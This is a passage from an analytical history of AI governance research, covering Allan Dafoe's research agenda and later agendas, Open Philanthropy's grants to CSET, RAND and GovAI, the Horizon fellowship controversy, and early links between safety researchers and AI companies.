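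Dafoe thanks 39 people in a note on the agenda's first page, including political scientists such as Duncan Snidal and Kenneth Schultz, and Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. The thirteen he thanks "especially" were closer to his own circle, and include Bostrom, Ord and Shulman, Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Jan Leike of DeepMind, and Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Employees of a funder of the research, and of companies that the research was about, had therefore commented on the list of questions. They knew the subject well, but outsiders might have pressed him harder about what he left out.

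The agenda partly described work that a small group in Oxford was already doing. Dafoe wanted to better understand China's resources and abilities, and GovAI had already published a report by Jeffrey Ding with an index for comparing countries' potential in AI. Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe were modelling how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more.

### Misuse within five years

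Six months before the agenda, many of the same people had published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It had a much shorter horizon than the agenda, considering only technology that already existed, at least in the laboratory, or was plausible within five years. It covered only deliberate harm and left out unemployment, accidental bias and the race to cut corners on safety, though it called system-wide threats such as the race "real, important, and urgent".

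Eleven of the 26 authors, including Dafoe, worked at FHI or CSER. The others included security specialists from the firm Endgame and the think tank CNAS, three people from OpenAI, and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

Brundage and colleagues divided the threats into digital, physical and political ones. For digital security, their main example was spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message for one particular victim. Such messages work better than mass emails but take more effort, which has limited how many people criminals can target this way. Software that researches each victim and writes the message lets them target many more. For physical security, they considered attacks that no human crew could direct, such as one by a swarm of thousands of tiny drones. Political threats included forged videos, targeted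 propaganda and cheaper surveillance. Many authoritarian governments already collected data on most of their citizens but could not afford to make good use of it, and they could use AI to identify whom to watch.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made four main recommendations, all mild. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously, the field should borrow good practices from areas such as computer security, and more kinds of people should join the discussion. Its questions for further study were bolder. They included whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, and whether governments could monitor the inputs to AI, including hardware, talent and data. The report also suggested studying "central access", in which customers use a system through its owner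 without holding a copy, so that the owner can limit misuse. Most of the leading companies now sell their best models this way, though they would have commercial reasons to do so anyway.

The authors warned that a company might cite safety to justify secrecy that really protected its profits. They did not agree on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI in the long run. They thought machines would be easier to secure than people, because even cybersecurity experts fall for well-written messages.

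The report gave the specialists something to discuss with officials who had no interest in superintelligence. A police force, for example, can act on a warning about forged voices without taking a view on the far future. The report was also narrower than the agenda, because it dealt with harms such as fraud, where there is a culprit to catch, while most of the catastrophes on Dafoe's list could happen without one.

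### Criteria for a world with superintelligence

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, by contrast, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century and asked what governments should want in that case. They wrote the paper in 2016, revised it in 2018 and published it as a book chapter two years later.

The three asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change each person's view of what governments should want, without trying to settle people's existing disagreements. For example, someone who thinks governments should give economic equality an importance of X should, under special circumstances Y, give it an importance of f(X) instead. If f moves most people's views in the same direction, it yields advice that socialists and libertarians could both use. They called this a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a map that attaches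 an arrow to every point.

Bostrom and colleagues argued that in a very rich world, how generous the powerful are matters less than whether they are generous at all. Paying every person $40,000 a year would have cost about $304 trillion with a population of 7.6 billion, nearly four times the world's annual output in 2017. If output grew 75-fold, the same payment would take only 5% of it, and even somebody who cares only a little about poverty would support it. They called such slight generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

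Other criteria concern who bears the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger from superintelligence, so by ordinary standards of fairness she should share the benefits if it goes well. The three also considered minds that run on computers. If such minds could suffer, a company might cause enormous suffering without anyone seeing it. One that could vote might copy itself a million times before an election. A democracy would then have to deny votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new ones, or let voting power go to whoever could pay for the most copies.

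They also thought some familiar principles might stop working. Consent makes many transactions acceptable, but it would mean little if a machine could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. People might then need their own AI adviser before a contract could bind them.

The method is less neutral than it looks, because its first criterion is rapid progress towards safe superintelligence, which someone who never wants it built will reject. Other criteria conflict with each other. The chapter calls for fast and decisive decisions, and possibly a single global authority if nothing else could prevent catastrophe, but also for concentrating power no more than necessary. It leaves the design of actual policies to others. The agenda repeats many of these criteria in its section on values, so much of Dafoe's account of ideal governance came from the chapter.

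### Dafoe's revision of 2020

In 2020 Dafoe set out three perspectives on how AI might develop. In the superintelligence perspective, one or a few machines have abilities far beyond any human's. In the ecology perspective, there is a large and varied population of systems, some more like services or companies than individuals. Robin Hanson had described one such world, in which software copies of human minds push biological people out of the economy without any single machine taking over. In the third perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity, and even fairly mundane systems could change warfare, wages and politics.

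He paired these with three kinds of risk. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, and an accident is an unintended harm that developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. Somebody close to the event could have stopped either of these, but no such person exists in the third case, structural risk. The combustion engine, for example, contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to blame any one engineer or driver for these, because they came from the way many people and countries responded to the same technology.

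A researcher's perspective affects what they should work on. Someone who expects superintelligence soon, from one of a few laboratories, should study those laboratories and help them become more careful. Someone who thinks better sensors might let one country find another's nuclear submarines should learn about deterrence, and may never need to work with AI developers. Dafoe thought existential-risk researchers often favoured the superintelligence perspective because it gave the most concrete account of how humanity could lose all power. He urged them to consider indirect causes too, because addressing those may prevent more harm, just as a campaign against smoking may prevent more cancer deaths than better chemotherapy.

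This was mainly a change of emphasis. The 2018 agenda already included great-power war, and in it Dafoe had written about "systemic risks" that competing parties could produce without any single system failing. In 2020 he added a reason to bring in far more kinds of expertise. In his later handbook chapter, he argued for an "expansive ambitious scope" to match the size of the challenges.

Dafoe acknowledged that the wider view makes it harder to set priorities. A person who thinks only superintelligence matters can ignore most of social science, but anyone who takes all three perspectives seriously has to decide, with little evidence, how much weight to give to antitrust law, nuclear strategy, labour economics and much else. Almost any subject can be connected to existential risk through a long enough series of steps, so the focus on extreme stakes no longer rules out much.

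### The agendas that followed

Matthijs Maas, whom Dafoe had thanked in 2018, reviewed the field's literature in 2023 in *Advanced AI Governance*. He sorted research by whether it clarified the problem, identified who could act and by what means, or recommended policies. The part on clarifying the problem covers nearly all of Dafoe's technical landscape, including timelines, computing power and the difficulty of alignment. Much of AI politics appears there too, or in the part on how companies and governments can influence AI. Ideal governance has no part of its own. The final part covers practical proposals, such as licences for developers, pauses and new international institutions.

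The change suggests that by 2023 people were asking researchers what to do. But Maas still found more organised work describing the problem than drafting concrete proposals. He estimated that he had captured at most about 70% of the research on many questions, partly because much of the key work was unpublished. If the unpublished work was largely policy advice, the field was more practical than it appears from the published literature.

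MIRI returned to governance with an agenda of its own, written for the US national security community as well as for researchers. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, listed about 400 questions and grouped them by what governments might do. Under an "off switch", countries would build the means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, and probably use them. Under a national project, the United States would race to develop advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. Under a light touch, companies would carry on much as they do now. Under a threat of sabotage, countries would hold back because each feared that rivals would attack its projects. The two researchers rated the dangers as follows:

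| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of people who already favoured a halt. They also cover only how dangerous each course would be if the world took it, and leave out how likely that is. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be hard to achieve, so a reader who thinks it nearly impossible could accept every rating and still work on something else.

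Three of the four dangers Barnett and Scher list match Dafoe's: loss of control, war, and permanent tyranny, which they count under lock-in. Their fourth is misuse, while his was value erosion. None of their chapters is about inequality, unemployment or public opinion. Dafoe had avoided telling researchers which questions to put first, but Barnett and Scher chose a policy and looked for what it required. He asked in general terms how outsiders might verify an agreement, while they ask which computers an inspector would need to monitor once a halt had begun.

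In 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published a list of "grand challenges" that an intelligence explosion might bring. It includes AI takeover and new weapons, but also the treatment of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, and how to share sudden abundance. The list is closer to the chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn than to Dafoe's agenda. There was now a research programme on matters that the 2018 agenda had covered in only four pages because they seemed remote.

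The questions that lasted best were about who might gain too much power, how to check that parties keep an agreement, how much computing power AI needs, and whether competition will leave time for safety. They remain useful to readers who want to stop AI, speed it up under American control, or spread its benefits. Dafoe put lie detection first in his list of abilities that might transform strategy, but it has been far less prominent.

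His forecast of a 10% chance that AI would be better than every human at every task by 2028 now looks too low. AI has not reached that point, but progress has been fast. He also seems to have misjudged the order of events. He expected AI advisers that could help citizens take part in politics to come relatively late, since they might need something close to human-like general intelligence. He noted that the systems of 2018 could not answer simple common-sense questions, and thought many kinds of transformative AI might come before AI had common sense. But language models learned to answer most such questions within a few years, and by 2023 millions of people were asking chatbots for advice.

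The predictions by Brundage and colleagues, which covered the five years to early 2023, were more accurate. By then, anyone could cheaply produce convincing text, pictures and voices, but nobody had attacked a city with thousands of tiny drones. Dafoe was right that AI research might not stay open, since the leading American companies no longer publish how they build their best models. His hopeful prediction about relations between China and the West failed soonest. One of the two conditions that had favoured an agreement in 2018 no longer held once the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

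## How money and careers built the field

Dafoe's agenda listed far more questions than the few people then working on AI governance could answer. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the field's later growth. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate possible grants and recommend the best ones to Good Ventures and, more recently, to other donors.

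Open Philanthropy began working on AI safety in 2015, the year it added money to the grant competition that Musk had funded. In 2016 its staff estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that this felt very bold at the time, though it later looked accurate or even conservative. The staff thought AI would most likely turn out well, but they considered a 10% chance of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution reason enough to prepare for the ways it might go badly.

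### An unusual test for grants

Open Philanthropy judged a governance grant by whether it would improve the outcome of transformative AI. Muehlhauser explained in 2020 that grantees did not need to share that aim. The foundation could pay a military think tank to study unreliable software even if nobody there was interested in superintelligence. But a project that would help many people now did not qualify if it had no bearing on transformative AI.

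Muehlhauser took his example of success from the end of the Cold War. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present the report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped draft, to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

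The story may overstate the foundations' role. One of Muehlhauser's footnotes quotes Carter recalling that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect", but it reached people who already wanted to act and needed a plan. Few officials in 2015 were looking for a plan for transformative AI, so a donor who hoped to repeat Carnegie's success also had to help create an audience for the advice.

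### Grants that might do harm

The foundation also struggled to decide what to advise. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe or shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make countries richer and their politics less hostile, or leave too little time for safety research. Muehlhauser called this sign uncertainty, because his team could not tell whether reaching such a goal would have a positive or negative effect.

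He worked through an example. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. Now suppose the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which leaves a 40% chance of no effect. Its expected value falls to

(0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units,

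and each unit costs $50,000. The grant is as likely to succeed as before, and twice as likely to help as to harm, but it has become half as good a use of money. If the chance of harm were 30%, a unit would cost $100,000. At 40% the grant would be worth nothing.

Open Philanthropy practises what it calls hits-based giving, in which it expects many grants to fail and hopes that a few great successes will make up for them. A harmful grant is worse than a failed one because it wastes its own money and also cancels out a success elsewhere. The foundation therefore sets a minimum for how much good it expects each dollar to do. If it refused to pay more than $40,000 per unit of good, it would make Muehlhauser's first grant and turn down his second.

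The same numbers help explain why research came first. If a study could show beforehand whether a goal was harmful, the foundation would drop any goal that was, and the second grant's expected value would rise from 20 units back to 40. The study would be worth up to 20 units for a single grant, and more if several grants depended on the same answer. Advocacy for a particular law gives no such protection, and if the law is a mistake, the campaign does the most damage when it succeeds.

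In 2020 Muehlhauser's team had no firm list of goals, because its views on what would help were still changing. It mostly paid for research, training and advice, and for people and institutions that would be useful whichever goals turned out to be right. It also supported advocacy for a few aims it had come to trust, such as better methods for ensuring that advanced AI systems are reliable.

This reasoning counts a grant not made as zero, which is right only if the same opportunity will still be there later. Support for a law can take years to build, and officials may ignore excellent research if voters and colleagues do not care about the subject. Muehlhauser himself later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the username lukeprog, that the greatest barrier to reducing the risks was a lack of political will. But he thought public argument could have only a limited effect while the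 evidence remained unclear and AI had caused few deaths. He credited most concrete progress to dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view.

### Why pay for research that nobody uses

Dafoe gave another reason to invest in people. In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, he estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from something other than the research product. He thought most people judge research by whether it answers an important question. He called this the product model and considered it suitable for work like developing a Covid-19 vaccine, where everyone knows what the finished product should do.

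Under his alternative, the field-building model, a project is also valuable because of what it does for the people involved. It can bring in experts from other subjects, teach researchers things that don't get written down, and give them the standing to be heard. It can also enlarge the network that new people join, and help screen, train and place them. A report on arms control that no diplomat reads could still be worth funding if its author is present when diplomats negotiate a treaty ten years later.

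Dafoe's main example was the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his story helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee that they might set off an arms race. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things nobody could have planned for, including espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe, and the personalities of Truman and Stalin. Dafoe concluded that a plan for controlling AI written many years ahead was almost guaranteed to fail. He still thought people would learn from trying to write one, and that experts with broad knowledge and the trust of those in power would be ready to write a better one when the time came.

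The 80% figure is Dafoe's guess, and he ran a centre that trained people, so he had an interest in donors agreeing with it. Valuing research for the people it trains also makes failure hard to detect. A donor can see whether a vaccine works, but when nobody reads a report, the donor can still hope that writing it made its author a better researcher. Dafoe reduced this problem by advising most people to concentrate on good research, because the other benefits mostly follow from it. Governments support basic science in much the same way, choosing projects on merit but justifying the budget partly by the trained people it produces.

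### Where the money went

Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that his foundation had made at least partly to support AI governance: one in 2015, four in 2016, six in 2017, seven in 2018, two in 2019 and 17 in 2020. He roughly estimated that 22 of them went almost entirely to governance. Early recipients included Dafoe's group at Yale, Robin Hanson, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The number of grants each year is a poor guide to the amount spent, because one of the two in 2019 was far larger than usual.

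That grant provided $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. It averaged $11 million a year, compared with the total of about $6.6 million that all organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligence spent in 2016. Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* described CSET as the country's largest centre on AI and policy.

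Open Philanthropy believed that national security officials often equated technological superiority with security, though superiority does not prevent accidents or arms races. It explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it hoped to correct this. Few of the centre's founding staff came from the existential-risk community. They included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a data scientist who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security, and a retired military appeals judge. The director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation and worked for years in global health, and the foundation thought he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible.

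In 2019 the foundation was the largest donor to work on governing advanced AI, but it also worried that governments might act too soon. It thought that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that CSET might bring this about by drawing officials' attention to the subject. It made the grant anyway, partly because it trusted Matheny's team to be careful.

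Open Philanthropy had written that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He joined the Biden White House in 2021, and that August the foundation gave CSET another $38.9 million. Matheny then became president of the RAND Corporation, a much older research organisation that advises the American government, and large gifts to RAND followed. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, he could decide how to spend the first $5.5 million, and he split it between a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, also to be spent at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records $6 million more in August 2024, and the foundation's records also list $2.5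 million in April 2024 and $2.5 million in May 2025.

GovAI received much less. It got $450,000 in 2020 and about $2.5 million over two years in December 2021, which Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building* describes as money for research and a "talent pipeline". Larger and more frequent awards followed, as the grant list from Open Philanthropy shows, and in June 2025 GovAI received another $2.8 million in Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*. These are the main awards to the three organisations, in millions of dollars, by the year in which the foundation made them:

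| Year | GovAI | CSET | RAND | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 55.0 | – | 55.0 |
| 2020 | 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 |
| 2021 | 2.5 | 46.9 | – | 49.5 |
| 2023 | 3.0 | – | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| 2024 | 3.5 | – | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2025 | 6.2 | – | 2.5 | 8.7 |

The figures are minimums because they leave out RAND's biosecurity grants and several other awards, including one to RAND in July 2024 and one to GovAI in May 2025. They also make spending look more uneven than it was, since CSET spread its money over several years. About 70% of the total went to a think tank that advises officials on security, and only about a tenth to GovAI, which Dafoe founded to study advanced AI. The foundation evidently thought that people with government experience could achieve more with the money, or at least that they could put a larger amount to use.

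### The second donor

For most of 2022, the field seemed to have another very large source of money. In February, Sam Bankman-Fried, a billionaire effective altruist who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on the long-term future. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund dissolved, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

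Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that the money strengthened longtermist organisations and helped bring their ideas into the mainstream, so that within a year the news media regularly discussed extinction from AI. The fund probably helped some groups grow, but the public's first experience of a capable chatbot is a more likely cause of most of the new coverage. ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX collapsed, and most of the coverage appeared after the fund had closed.

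The fund's end left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, and groups that had counted on a second donor had to find other funding. It also damaged effective altruism's reputation. Nearly a year later, a newspaper article about AI fellowships in Washington still introduced the movement through its connection to Bankman-Fried.

### From a careers website to a Senate office

Young people who wanted to work on AI governance often started with 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do the most good through their work. Open Philanthropy supported it in 2018, 2019 and 2020, and Muehlhauser praised its career guides, podcast and job listings on AI governance.

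Dafoe was a guest on that podcast in May 2018 (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*). He said his group had almost a dozen people working in it and was "struggling with building a career pipeline" for the many others who wanted to join. As in his agenda, he advised newcomers to start from their own skills and interests, and he added that they should ask which scholars or policymakers they would be comfortable working with.

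Conferences and advice also helped people find one another. Dafoe repeated a story about a doctoral student and supervisor who met at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and only then learned that they were both interested in AI safety. Dafoe thought the subject had been almost taboo among AI researchers.

Reading usually came next. Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates in online forums and takes a job building language models. They say real careers have followed much the same path. Later, people could also take organised courses, such as BlueDot Impact's free online courses on AI governance, which have set readings and small-group discussions.

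The next step was a fellowship, which gave people a few months of supervised research and an affiliation that employers would recognise. GovAI started its fellowship in the summer of 2019 and received more than 250 applications for five places. Many people were evidently interested, but few could supervise or pay them. GovAI planned two groups of fellows for 2020.

Choosing one applicant in fifty also gave GovAI some power over who entered the field. A think tank that hires a former fellow relies partly on GovAI's judgement, which saves it time, one of the benefits Dafoe had in mind. But if the selectors prefer applicants who already share their views, people across the field will think more alike.

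People moved from GovAI into think tanks and companies, and some belonged to two institutions at once. In 2019 Miles Brundage was both a GovAI affiliate and an OpenAI employee. Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy, studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate, and then became CSET's director of strategy. She and GovAI's Jeffrey Ding both testified to the US Congress in 2019 about AI in China. Remco Zwetsloot, a doctoral student at GovAI, also did research at CSET. He later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks and pays their salaries.

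These careers show that the route existed, but not how many people would have reached similar posts without it. Brundage was already working on a doctorate in the subject when he joined OpenAI, and Matheny's appointments had more to do with his government service than with any fellowship. The route probably made the most difference to graduates with no contacts in Washington, who would otherwise have had to pursue their interest unpaid and find an employer on their own.

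### Funded fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* drew wider attention to Horizon by reporting that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through it. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. A Horizon fellow was working on AI or biosecurity for each of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI.

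American law allows non-profit organisations to pay for fellows in government. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a government watchdog, argued that fellows should not work on matters in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy wanted Congress to pay attention to catastrophic risk and had ties to companies that new rules might cover. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on its board. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that routing the money through Horizon might hide its source.

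Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not choose fellows for their belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. Both pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. Horizon's arrangement was therefore ordinary, but that does not answer Stretton's objection, which would also apply to other funders with policy interests.

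A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 weakens the reply about screening. In it, the foundation described suitable candidates as people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. The foundation therefore seems to have wanted people interested in the subject, without requiring them to reach its conclusions.

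*Fortune* (2023) went too far in summarising Politico's findings as covert influence. Politico took much of its information about the fellows from Horizon's own website, where anyone could read their biographies. Readers of those biographies would have found it harder to see who ultimately paid, so Skaggs had a better case for fuller disclosure than *Fortune* had for calling the influence "covert".

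The evidence that fellows changed policy is thin. They would help draft legislation, according to a programme page, and two attended a closed Senate forum on AI. But Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Heinrich's and Blumenthal's offices said the senators made their own decisions. Offices have an obvious reason to say so, but Politico did not identify any clause a fellow put into a bill.

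Its best evidence of an attempt to shape legislation was an April 2023 email in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of another donor's policy network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million that same month. RAND said that the proposal was not yet final and that no funder could influence its analysis.

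Alstott may well have written the proposal before RAND spent any of the money. He was already an effective altruist and had worked with Matheny in the White House. Open Philanthropy's influence is generally hard to judge because a donor who picks people with similar views has no need to tell them what to write. The money can therefore make a difference even if nobody gives instructions. It allowed people who already held those views to spend more time on them, and from well-known institutions.

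Critics also feared that licences would protect leading companies from new competitors, but Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners". Open Philanthropy's network therefore sometimes disagreed with the companies close to it.

Supporters and critics agreed that Congress had too few staff who understood technology. Zwetsloot said he hoped government offices would one day have enough experts of their own not to need programmes like Horizon's. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who studies present harms, thought her allies were less organised and less well funded than the effective altruists. Both views suggest that money mattered because so few others offered offices the same help.

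### A close community

Ahmed and colleagues, working with others at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, studied how people in this network form their beliefs. They examined the community's online forums and careers advice, its forecasts about AI, its safety research, and its prize competitions to learn how social habits and ways of producing knowledge keep the community together.

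Researchers who studied the field concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and AI safety researchers had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true. The community's activities reinforce one another. Someone might choose a career because of a forecast, publish research on a forum whose readers accept that forecast, and win a prize from judges who read the same forum. Community members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where their ideas continue to shape discussion of AI.

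The study describes one community and does not compare it in depth with others. Economists also read the same journals, train each other's students and give each other prizes, and so do fairness researchers. Showing that AI safety is unusually closed would require a similar study of another field. The study is more persuasive on how the community spreads its ideas, because it is easy to observe people moving from forums to paid jobs.

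Campos and Schiff report a similar criticism, that AI safety is nearly a monoculture, and trace this partly to the rationalists, a community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings and values open argument and numerical estimates. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building a separate community, researchers may have lost some of the strengths of universities as well as their faults. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, provides a little direct evidence about technical alignment. Navaie checked ten papers and found none that cited an independent test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample was very small, had no comparison group, and included no governance papers.

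Open Philanthropy replies that it funds opposing views. Berger and Oehlsen mention two papers by groups it had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens, and the other, from RAND, found that existing models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The foundation also held an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged the foundation's thinking. These examples show that a grantee could publish unwelcome results. But both disputes were about how large the catastrophic risks are, and someone who thought the whole subject was a distraction would have been less likely to apply.

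### What one main donor changed

Of the money's effects, the creation of institutions is the easiest to show. Open Philanthropy's grant launched CSET, and CSET's other support was small by comparison, such as the $2 million for work on AI and cybersecurity listed in the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. Horizon's founders started their programme while they were consultants to Open Philanthropy. Both organisations might have appeared with other donors, but probably not as early or at the same size.

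The donor's preferences also ruled out some grants. In a forum discussion in late 2024, Muehlhauser, again posting as lukeprog, confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. A critic argued that this discouraged groups from working with Republicans, because Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. By the critic's figures, Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, so other donors would have needed to give more than $30 million a year to raise their share above 5%.

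Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong, particularly for his own team, and the critic accepted that the share might be much lower in AI governance. Muehlhauser also said that his team had searched for right-of-centre projects for years, had found other donors for the good ones, and had more money than promising proposals to fund. The critic replied that proposals were scarce partly because people expected Good Ventures to turn them down, in which case the number of applications cannot settle the argument.

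Advocacy for a pause in AI development raises the same difficulty. A comment on the 2023 forum post *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA* repeats campaigner Holly Elmore's claim that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence inside AI companies. The claim is second-hand, and uncertainty about whether such a campaign would do good or harm would have given Open Philanthropy a separate reason to hold back. An outsider who knew only that a campaign had no grant could not tell which reason had mattered.

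A main donor can also decide how long an organisation has to find other support. Open Philanthropy gave an "exit grant" of about $1.9 million to the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a prominent 2023 statement on extinction risk. The grant was meant to cover roughly one more year of the centre's work.

By 2025 Open Philanthropy had become more willing to fund advocacy. It gave about $580,000 to Good Ancestors, which campaigns in Australia for policies against catastrophic risk. It also advertised for someone to lead its "US AI policy engagement and advocacy work". According to the advertisement, the foundation's nine-person AI governance team aimed to give away more than $150 million a year. Berger and Oehlsen said that experts now agreed more about the worst risks and that evidence for some of them had begun to appear. They supported requiring large developers to adopt certain safety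 practices, but remained sceptical of regulation aimed at smaller harms.

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, says the funder expected its spending on the subject to keep growing that year. Researchers could study how such money affects what grantees say by comparing their work before and after their first grant. They could also compare successful applicants with similar ones who were turned down, but foundations rarely publish the names of the people they reject.

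## How the ideas entered AI companies

People who worried about superintelligence had access to the companies trying to build it before they had much access to governments. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Campos and Schiff describe DeepMind, which started in 2010, as the first AI company with the stated aim of building AGI.

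OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit. Elon Musk, who had funded the Future of Life Institute's grants that year, joined Thiel, Sam Altman and others in promising it $1 billion. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked on AI safety, attended the founding dinner, and each led OpenAI's safety team for a time. After 2020 they left, Amodei to start Anthropic and Christiano to start the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. So people in or close to the specialists' circle had some part in the early history of all three companies whose models now lead the field.

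The founders had motives besides fear of extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls joining the field in 2014 hoping to find treatments for diseases, and working on its risks by 2016. He and Christiano were also less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. They expected AI to improve gradually and thought people could solve the basic safety problems. On that view, researchers can learn from each new model, and they need access to the best ones, which companies own. Someone who expected a sudden leap to superintelligence would have had much less reason to work at OpenAI.

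Governance researchers moved into companies too. Miles Brundage went to OpenAI, and so did Jade Leung of GovAI, who later became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute. Allan Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he was informally advising Hassabis and Legg before he joined DeepMind in 2021. He thought he could do more from inside the company, where he would understand the decisions they faced and could advise many other people. He argued that at turning points in history, a lot depends on who is present and what ideas they bring.

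Dafoe's academic work gives a reason to doubt this. He had studied how far people control technological change, and argued that a technology opens a door but military and economic competition "forces us through". If that is right, an adviser can make a company more careful only as far as competition with its rivals allows.

### The $30 million grant

Open Philanthropy tried to gain influence more formally. In March 2017 it recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. The total was eight times the $3.75 million it gave MIRI that October, also over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). According to Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the OpenAI grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined.

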